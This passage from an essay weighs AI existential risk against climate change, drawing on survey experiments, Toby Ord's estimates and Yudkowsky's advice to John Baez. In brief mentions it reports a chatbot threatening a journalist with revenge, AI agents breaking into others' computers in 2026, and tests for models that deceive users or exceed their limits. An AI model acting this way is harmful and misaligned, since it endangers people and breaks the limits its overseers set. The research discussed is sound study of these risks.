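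The hopeful text raised people's ratings of AI's effect on the environment by about 21 points on a scale from −100 to 100, and the gloomy text lowered them by 29. The hopeful text also raised support for government subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points. It lowered support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by about 4 points, but that drop could be due to chance. It was not statistically significant even on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass because it counts only changes in the predicted direction. The gloomy text raised support for those rules by about 5 points, which was significant on the same test.

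So good news about AI makes people want more AI, and may make them slightly less keen to regulate it. This is relevant to Schmidt's case for letting AI companies use the energy they need, but it doesn't show whether people would stop supporting a carbon tax. The hopeful text also said that AI could cut emissions from buildings by up to 90% if governments combined it with efficiency policies and clean power, so it gave readers no reason to think policy unnecessary.

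A proper test would give some people a credible article arguing that AI will solve climate change by about 2045, and give others an article about AI that doesn't mention the climate. A third group could read that AI will help only if emissions fall too. The researchers would check that the first article made people expect AI to solve the problem, then measure support for a carbon tax and offer participants real money to keep or give to a climate charity. The study would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Brodeur and colleagues planned for at least 394 per group, which is enough to detect an effect twice that size.

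Asking people what they already believe won't settle whether hope of a technical fix reduces effort. *Conditional Values* (2026), an analysis of attitudes to AI across countries, finds that a general belief in the benefits of science and technology is the best predictor of a favourable view of AI. People with that belief may also be readier to trust climate scientists. If they support climate policy more than average, a survey could make hope about AI look helpful even if that hope made each of them do a little less.

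### Whether fear of AI crowds out other worries

The fatalistic form of the argument raises a similar concern about attention. Critics say that talk of existential risk from AI (human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects) distracts people from harms AI does now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this claim into steps and examines each one. Talk of doom might, for instance, create hype that brings in investment and draws attention away from present harms. But the release of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk of doom, and more investment needn't make anyone neglect present harms.

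In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They recruited everyone through the survey site Prolific, balanced the samples by gender and ideology, and let nobody take part twice.

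Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. In the first experiment, participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this rating mixed up likelihood and impact, so the second experiment asked separately how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The third used all three ratings.

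People in every group worried more about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses than about extinction. They rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to do so, but thought the two would have about equal impact. Headlines about extinction made AI seem more capable of catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. The adjusted p-value accounts for the large number of hypotheses the researchers tested, and a value below 0.05 is usually considered significant.

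| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
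| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, including the only statistically significant one. The one decrease, of 0.42 points in the second experiment, is the largest change in the table and only just misses the threshold for significance. But the third experiment didn't reproduce it, and a decrease of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely given that experiment's figures. The paper's title is a little too confident, but its conclusion that there is no consistent evidence of distraction seems right.

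A fair test of distraction would also make people choose which harms to prioritize. Participants could rate every harm as serious, whereas a regulator with ten inspectors has to decide which harms they investigate. Hoes and Gilardi also measured how important people thought other social issues were, which would be more relevant to climate change, but the paper concentrates on the three ratings of AI.

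*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the study as support for a general rule that people who worry about one danger from AI tend to worry about the others. That may well be true of dangers with the same source, but it's less obvious for AI and the climate, which have different experts, campaigners and remedies.

### Asking about AI and climate together

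*Putting AI Concerns in Perspective* (2023), by the polling company GlobeScan, reports that 64% of people surveyed in 31 countries and territories called climate change a very serious global challenge, while 26% said the same of AI. This suggests that AI had not displaced much concern about the climate by 2023, although the survey predates most of the recent progress in AI.

Those totals don't show whether the two worries compete. Everyone who worried about AI could also have worried about the climate. It's also possible that nobody had both worries, since 64% and 26% add up to less than 100%. If the worries were unrelated, about 17% of people would have had both. A larger overlap would suggest that the worries rise together, and a smaller one would suggest that they compete. No published survey seems to report this overlap.

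Newer American polls suggest that many people see AI as another reason to worry about the climate. In AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025), 72% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI's effect on the environment, and nearly twice as many expected AI to hurt the environment as to help it.

Few Americans seem to expect a technical fix. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,524 adults in March 2026. About half said that technology companies could do a lot about climate change, but few expected technology to solve the problems climate change causes. About six in ten thought that the world's countries would not do enough to avoid the worst effects.

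The share of Americans willing to pay a carbon fee of $1 a month fell from 52% in 2021 to 38% in 2025, according to a poll by EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (2025). AI improved enormously over those years, but hope of a technological rescue probably explains little of the drop, because so few people expect technology to solve climate change.

Fear of extinction doesn't seem to dominate public thinking about AI either. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public, whereas concern rises when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health.

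### Ministers, investors and donors

Nearly all of these studies measured what ordinary people said or did soon after reading a short text. But the people most likely to act on the hopeful argument are few and unusual. Clatterbuck and her co-author heard it from potential funders, and one foundation dropping its climate programme could matter more than a small shift in opinion among thousands of survey participants. Gernot Wagner, who helped run the Facebook experiment, told Anthropocene Magazine (*Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action*, 2024) that public opinion "matters a lot less than what vested interests want". An oil company, for example, could find it useful to claim that AI will fix the climate, even without believing it.

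Fear of AI may also affect institutions differently from the public. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against a simple account in which AI fears distract individuals, but says it leaves open the effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Researchers could study some of this from budgets and grant records, but they would need to find out where the money went, because a donor who moves a grant from climate work to AI safety may think AI more urgent without believing that the climate problem will solve itself.

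A belief that someone has held for years may also affect behavior differently from one they have just picked up from a headline. A long-held belief can influence a choice of career or whether to buy a house near the sea, and friends who share it may strengthen it. McCluskey had been thinking about the singularity for some time when he admitted that it had made him complacent about cryonics, and no short experiment could have detected that. Researchers would have to follow the same people for years, asking regularly when they expect powerful AI and what they expect it to solve, and checking whether their donations, votes and work change after their expectations do.

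## Comparing risks: the case for near-term problems first

A donor who moves money from climate work to AI safety may simply think AI is a more important problem than climate change. Judging whether she is right requires comparing the two directly.

Effective altruists usually compare problems by scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is how much of it people could solve with more effort, and neglectedness is how little they spend on it now. One formula combines them:

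good per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The last factor depends only on current spending. An extra million dollars raises a $10 million budget by 10%, but a $1 trillion budget by only 0.0001%. So spending more on the largest problem isn't always the best use of extra money.

### Ord's estimates

The best-known figures for scale come from Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which estimates the chance that each of several dangers will cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a permanent dystopia. A famine that killed a hundred million people wouldn't count unless it led to one of these.

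| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage, including resource depletion | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All dangers together, including others not listed here | 1 in 6 |

These numbers are based on different kinds of evidence. For natural dangers such as asteroids, Ord relies on humanity's record of surviving for about 2,000 centuries. If the risk had been 1% a century, the chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion. He therefore puts the risk from asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars at less than one in 2,000 per century, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Precipice*. There is no comparable record for dangers that people have recently created.

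Ord explained his figure for AI in *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they do, a 20% chance that they lose control of their future. Multiplying the two gives 10%. Both estimates are personal judgements, and someone who agreed with the first but put the second at 2% would get 1%.

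The climate estimate has more physics behind it. Ord had hoped to rule out a runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans evaporate and all complex life dies. He found a paper in *Nature* concluding that no amount of carbon dioxide could cause one. Scientists were less sure about a "moist greenhouse" effect, which might add about 40°C, though they thought it unlikely. According to the leading models, burning all the fossil fuel people can confidently reach would warm the planet by 9 to 13°C by 2300. Most of the existential risk lies in extremes like these, so Ord's low estimate does not rule out enormous harm from ordinary warming.

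In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, MichaelA was surprised by the estimate for other environmental damage and tentatively thought it too high, but admitted to having no real argument. Wiblin and colleagues cite a figure from Ord's book that gives this view some support. If honeybees and all other pollinators disappeared, world crop production would fall by only 3 to 8%. That would be a disaster for many farmers and for wildlife, but people would still have most of their food.

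### Revisions and doubts

In February 2024 Ord reviewed his estimates in a talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He thought the climate risk had fallen, partly because the world was no longer heading for the highest of the standard emission paths, on which scientists had based many of their direst predictions. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of how much the planet warms if carbon dioxide doubles. When he wrote the book, the likely range was 1.5 to 4.5°C, with about a one-in-six chance of more. The newer range was 2.5 to 4°C, with a 95% chance of less than 5°C. The change in emissions came from what people did, while the new warming estimate showed that the danger had always been smaller than scientists feared.

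Ord called the picture for AI mixed and gave no new estimate of the risk. Language models were reassuring because they learn a great deal about human values from the text they are trained on and don't have to act as independent agents. Governments were also taking the danger more seriously, but the largest technology companies had begun to race each other. The reassurance about agents has since weakened, because companies have turned language models into agents, as Ord expected, and in 2026 some of those agents broke into other people's computers.

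In the book, Ord wrote that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. A reader of MichaelA's post observed that this is roughly the error from rounding to the nearest power of ten. If the AI figure is three times too high and the climate figure three times too low, AI is still about eleven times as dangerous. If each is wrong by a factor of ten in the same directions, they are equal at 1 in 100. MichaelA thought errors of that size might remain even after years of research.

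The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and rejects such forecasts as a basis for government decisions. Past data can't establish how large the risk is either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a count of deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but only from the AI that exists now.

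The highest figure in such a ranking is also likely to be too high. If someone estimates the size of twenty risks and makes a random error in each estimate, the top risk probably ranks first partly because its size was overestimated. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse, and it is worst where the evidence is thinnest, as it is for AI.

For all these reasons, the 100-to-1 ratio deserves very little trust. But a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide how much to spend on it, and spending nothing makes sense only if the risk is very small or nobody can reduce it.

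### An extra million dollars

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that the world will spend $1 billion on preventing an AI catastrophe and $1 trillion on climate change, and that doubling either budget would remove a tenth of the existential risk.

If the risk from AI is 10%, as Ord estimates, doubling the AI budget removes one percentage point of it. A million dollars is a thousandth of that budget, so it reduces the risk by about a thousandth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, that saves 80,000 lives on average. Spent on climate change, the same sum reduces the risk by only 1 in 10 billion, which saves less than one life. AI's advantage is a factor of 100 from scale multiplied by a factor of 1,000 from neglectedness.

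For comparison, the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that bed nets save a life for about $5,000, so a million dollars would save about 200 people.

| What a million dollars buys | Existential risk | Share removed by doubling the budget | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, Ord's estimate | 10% | 10% | 80,000 |
| AI safety, a more sceptical view | 1% | 1% | 800 |
| AI safety, a very sceptical view | 0.1% | 1% | 80 |
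| Climate work, existential risk only | 0.1% | 10% | 0.8 |
| Bed nets | – | – | 200 |

This calculation ignores future generations, yet AI safety still beats bed nets if the risk is above 0.25% and doubling the budget would remove a hundredth of that risk. At anything close to Ord's estimate, the case for AI safety doesn't depend on counting trillions of unborn people, although people often assume it does.

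Tractability is the least certain number in the table, because nobody knows what doubling the budget would achieve. The number could even be negative, meaning that more money would make things worse. Ord notes that the labs working on general AI, once cautious and academic, came to depend for computing power on corporate partners who wanted products quickly. A donor who had funded such a lab to make AI safer might have helped start a race.

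The climate row also undervalues climate work, because most of its benefit has nothing to do with extinction. If a good project avoids emissions at $20 a tonne, a million dollars avoids 50,000 tonnes. In DICE-AI, a tonne emitted in 2025 does $84 of damage under weak policy without AI, so the project prevents about $4.2 million of damage. That is an excellent return, but almost anyone would value 200 lives at more than $4.2 million. However, the damage figure counts a dollar lost by a poor farmer the same as a dollar lost by a banker, so it understates the harm to the people warming hurts most.

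### Yudkowsky's advice to Baez

In an interview that the mathematical physicist John Baez published in 2011, Yudkowsky argued that work on AI should take priority. Baez was leaving pure mathematics and quantum gravity for something more practical and wanted to know what to work on. Yudkowsky told him to look for a problem with high impact, high variance, possible points of leverage and few people working on it. High variance means that the outcome could be very good or very bad, so effort might change it a great deal. Yudkowsky thought the best choice was to work out how to give a self-improving AI goals that stay stable as it rewrites itself. He thought no other problem seriously rivalled it on any three of the four criteria together.

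In the last instalment Baez asked about the environment. He believed a mass extinction was under way and that even small actions now could decide which species survived. He imagined optimists replying that nanotechnology would clean the air and scientists would revive lost species from their DNA. But he wondered, "What if the world goes to hell before our technology saves us?"

Yudkowsky had no firm idea when AI would arrive, though he guessed that his own behaviour implied a median date of about 2030, and he said his decisions didn't depend on the date. He didn't promise that it would arrive in time or tell Baez that nobody would miss the species. This position was very different from his 1996 claim that transhuman minds would solve everything "in seconds".

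Yudkowsky argued that people's feelings are a poor guide to scale. In one experiment, researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People seem to picture one bird and pay for that. Yudkowsky then compared a future in which 95% of today's species survive the century with one in which 80% do. He thought this difference was very small compared with the difference between a flourishing civilisation that lasts billions of years and no civilisation at all. He could see the next dollar going to the environment if ten people worked on that and millions worked on friendly AI, but the situation was the other way round, so he advised Baez to choose "not environmentalism".

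The argument from neglectedness was very strong in 2011, when hardly anyone worked on AI safety, but it is weaker now. Ord reported in early 2024 that Britain and the United States had each set up a national AI safety institute and that 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration on the subject. Far more people still work on climate change, but the gap has narrowed.

The comparison with species also leaves out the harm to people, which is most of what worries people about warming. Yudkowsky accepted that an environmental catastrophe could bring down civilisation. But he thought another might rise within a century or two, so by his standard the loss would matter only if our civilisation had better prospects than its successor. Anyone who cares about the people who would die in the collapse will object that this standard ignores their deaths.

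Baez answered "Ably argued!" A LessWrong post, *What To Do*, quotes from the reply he wrote on his blog that April. He chose to continue with his Azimuth Project, which included work on the mathematics of complex networks, and said it was at least "trying something new". Some LessWrong readers took this as a refusal to follow an argument he couldn't answer. Baez corrected them in the comments on *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*. He said the interview had helped persuade him not to do environmentalism "in the customary sense", and that his new work should involve mathematics because he had spent forty years getting good at it. So he had accepted the point about neglectedness and applied it within the cause he already cared about, since a field as large as climate change has parts that almost nobody works on.

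### Small certain goods and vast unlikely ones

Baez also defended choosing a high chance of doing a small amount of good, such as by teaching mathematics, over a tiny chance of doing a vast amount. A commenter called this confused, citing a proof by John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern that anyone whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the average of some quantity, which they called utility. Baez replied that the conditions don't hold when a person makes a choice only once and can't list the options.

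He didn't need to reject the theorem, because it doesn't require utility to rise in proportion to the number of lives saved. Suppose one project is certain to save ten people and another has a one-in-a-million chance of saving 100 million. The second saves 100 on average, but someone who values each additional life a little less than the one before can consistently choose the first. The drawback is that they must accept that the hundred-millionth person matters less than the tenth.

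Many people distrust this kind of arithmetic for the simpler reason that, as another commenter put it, it may be easier to imagine ever larger stakes than ever smaller probabilities. Once the stakes include a galaxy full of descendants, almost any probability seems large enough, and a clever person could justify nearly any project that way.

That is a good objection to arguments that depend on a galaxy, but it's weaker against Ord's estimate, since 10% isn't a tiny probability. One donor's million dollars has a tiny chance of preventing the catastrophe, but a thousand such donations would together reduce the risk by about a percentage point in the example above. People accept the same reasoning about voting and vaccination.

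Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, attacks the vast stakes in a different way. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is *r* in every century, and each century that humanity survives is worth *v*. Then surviving this century is worth *v*/*r* on average, counting the centuries that follow. Cutting this century's risk by a share *f* raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so its value is

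*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century of human life, whether the risk is 1 in 6 or 1 in 1,000. When the risk is higher, cutting it by a tenth removes more danger, but there is less future to save because a later catastrophe will probably end it anyway.

The usual reply is that the danger is temporary. If the risk is 1 in 6 this century and 1 in 1,000 in every later one, surviving this century gives humanity another 1,000 centuries on average, and cutting the present risk by a tenth adds about 17. But something has to bring the risk down, such as Bostrom's friendly superintelligence, which would protect people from all other dangers. The claim that AI safety is overwhelmingly more important than everything else therefore tends to rely on a premise of the hopeful argument. A weaker claim, that AI safety is very important, doesn't need that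 premise. Even if the risk stays at 1 in 6 every century, the same cut adds a tenth of a century of human life, which is still worth an enormous amount.

### Present suffering and quick feedback

The case for near-term problems is stronger when it rests on the quality of the evidence than on the certainty of the harm. Researchers have measured the effect of bed nets in controlled trials, so the figure of 200 lives might be wrong by a factor of two or three, while the figure of 80,000 could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. People often start by arguing that malaria and heatwaves kill people every year, whereas an AI catastrophe might never happen. That isn't enough on its own, because a 10% chance of losing 8 billion people still amounts to 800 million expected deaths, a figure that already accounts for the uncertainty. People also insure their homes against fires that will probably never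 happen.

Feedback makes this difference larger over time. A charity that hands out nets can check whether people sleep under them and whether fewer children fall ill, then change its methods the following year. An AI safety group can't tell whether its work prevented a catastrophe, because it can't observe what would have happened otherwise. It may spend decades on a useless approach without finding out. Some climate work has the same problem, such as research into the collapse of ocean currents, but anyone can check whether a coal plant has closed.

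Defenders of AI safety can fairly answer that some of their work now has quick feedback too. Researchers can test whether a model deceives its users or exceeds the limits set for it, then change the training and test it again. They still can't be sure that what works on current systems will work on a superintelligence.

Some people think the comparison shouldn't rest on total harm. On this view, a person who can save a drowning child must do so, even if the same hour of work might slightly reduce the chance of a distant disaster. Rich countries have a further duty to address climate change because their emissions are doing the harm, and they can't meet that duty by giving to another cause, even a better one.

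An AI catastrophe would also kill identifiable people, though, including children saved by bed nets. If AI companies are risking the lives of people who never agreed to it, the duty not to harm others applies to them at least as strongly as to oil companies. So the argument from duty gives governments a good reason to keep the climate promises they have made, but it doesn't give uncommitted donors a reason to ignore AI.

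Ord does not fit neatly into either camp, because he first worked on global poverty and founded Giving What We Can, whose members have pledged over $1 billion to effective charities.

### Climate change as a cause of other dangers

A commenter on the Baez interview objected that Yudkowsky's comparison overlooks an indirect effect of global warming. Warming affects society, and anything that affects society has some effect on existential risk. Crop failures and migration could raise tensions between states, and frightened states are less likely to sign treaties or allow inspectors into their laboratories. Military planners often call climate change a "threat multiplier" for this reason.

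Ord uses the term "risk factor" for something that makes other catastrophes more likely. In his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he estimated that war between great powers contributes more than one percentage point of existential risk over the next century. If warming made such a war 10% more likely, it would add about 0.1 percentage points. That is as much as Ord's estimate of the direct risk from climate change, so including it would double climate change's contribution to existential risk.

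On Ord's figures, even if warming caused every great-power war this century, it would add something like one percentage point of existential risk, compared with ten for AI. Yudkowsky had anticipated this kind of argument in the interview, saying that a short-term problem never has perfect leverage over existential risk, so a discount must apply, probably a large one. Unless the indirect effect is very strong, someone worried about AI should usually work on AI.

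The argument is weaker still for emission cuts because they act slowly. If the world halved its emissions tomorrow, the planet would be less than 0.1°C cooler in 2035 than it would have been without the cut. That could hardly make the 2030s more peaceful, but grain reserves, drought-resistant crops and agreements over shared rivers could. So for anyone who expects AI within about ten years, the link between climate and war is mainly a reason to prepare for bad harvests. For someone who expects AI in 2060, cutting emissions would help keep the world governable when it arrives.

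### Harms from present AI

Some critics hold that talk of superintelligence hides the damage AI already does. Baez came to share some of their concerns. When he introduced *Interview with Micah Zarin* in June 2026, he regretted forgetting to mention in it that current AI wastes a lot of energy, that companies hope to use it to lay people off, and that "oligarchs" use it to extract money from everyone. He called these points obvious.

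In their experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that headlines about extinction make people care less about present harms, though a company could still use a distant danger to look responsible while it fights rules on privacy or labour. But nothing on the critics' list would matter more than extinction if extinction were likely. Their case therefore depends on the belief that extinction is very unlikely or that nobody can do much about it yet.

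People worried about present harms and people worried about superintelligence often want similar things in practice. Ord describes how Microsoft, hoping to take business from Google's search engine, released a chatbot that threatened a journalist with revenge for a critical story. The bot was simulating a vengeful character more than pursuing a plan. The first group would object that Microsoft had put an unsafe product in front of the public, and the second that it had failed to control what the bot did and was racing anyway. Independent testing before release and legal liability afterwards would address both complaints.

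Other remedies address only near-term risks or only long-term ones. Limiting the computing power used to train new models wouldn't help workers who have already lost their jobs to existing models, and banning facial recognition wouldn't make a superintelligence safer.

### Benefits that arrive early

Believing in the singularity can be a reason to put near-term problems first. In the arrival-rate example, a benefit due in three years kept most of its value, while one due in forty years kept very little. Someone who holds this belief and cares about the climate, health or poverty should shift towards work that helps people soonest.

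Cleaner indoor air is one candidate. Ord points out that people on planes caught surprisingly little Covid, largely because planes filter their air well. Similar filters in schools and offices, together with ultraviolet lamps that kill germs, would reduce colds and flu straight away. They would also slow a new pandemic, including an engineered one, before anyone detected it, and they require little change in behaviour. People worried about this winter's flu or about AI-designed viruses can therefore support the same equipment. Fitting it to most of the world's buildings would take many years, so someone who expects AI by 2030 would start with hospitals and crowded schools.

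The same reasoning changes the order of priorities within climate work. Suppose half the benefit of closing a coal plant near a city comes from cleaner air within ten years, and 30% of the later benefit remains after AI arrives. The closure keeps 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 65%, of its value. A project that stores carbon in remote soil and delivers only 5% of its benefit in the first ten years keeps about 34%. Fixing methane leaks also moves up the list. Methane traps a lot of heat but stays in the air for only about a decade, so cutting it slows warming quickly.

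Putting near-term problems first generally favours adaptation, but not all of it. Heatwave warnings and cooling centres save lives the next summer, but a sea wall that will matter only in the 2060s takes as long to bring benefits as most emission cuts do.

If everyone made this shift and AI then came late or never solved the problem, people in 2066 would inherit a hotter world with few defences. A single donor can reasonably concentrate on quick benefits because others are still building those defences, but a national government can't rely on others to build them. Baez similarly told Yudkowsky that with billions of people on the planet, "we don't all have to do the same thing".

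None of this favours doing less overall. A donor who expects the singularity soon has a reason to move her money from a forty-year forestry project to heat shelters, but not to keep it for herself, because people will still need the shelters next summer.
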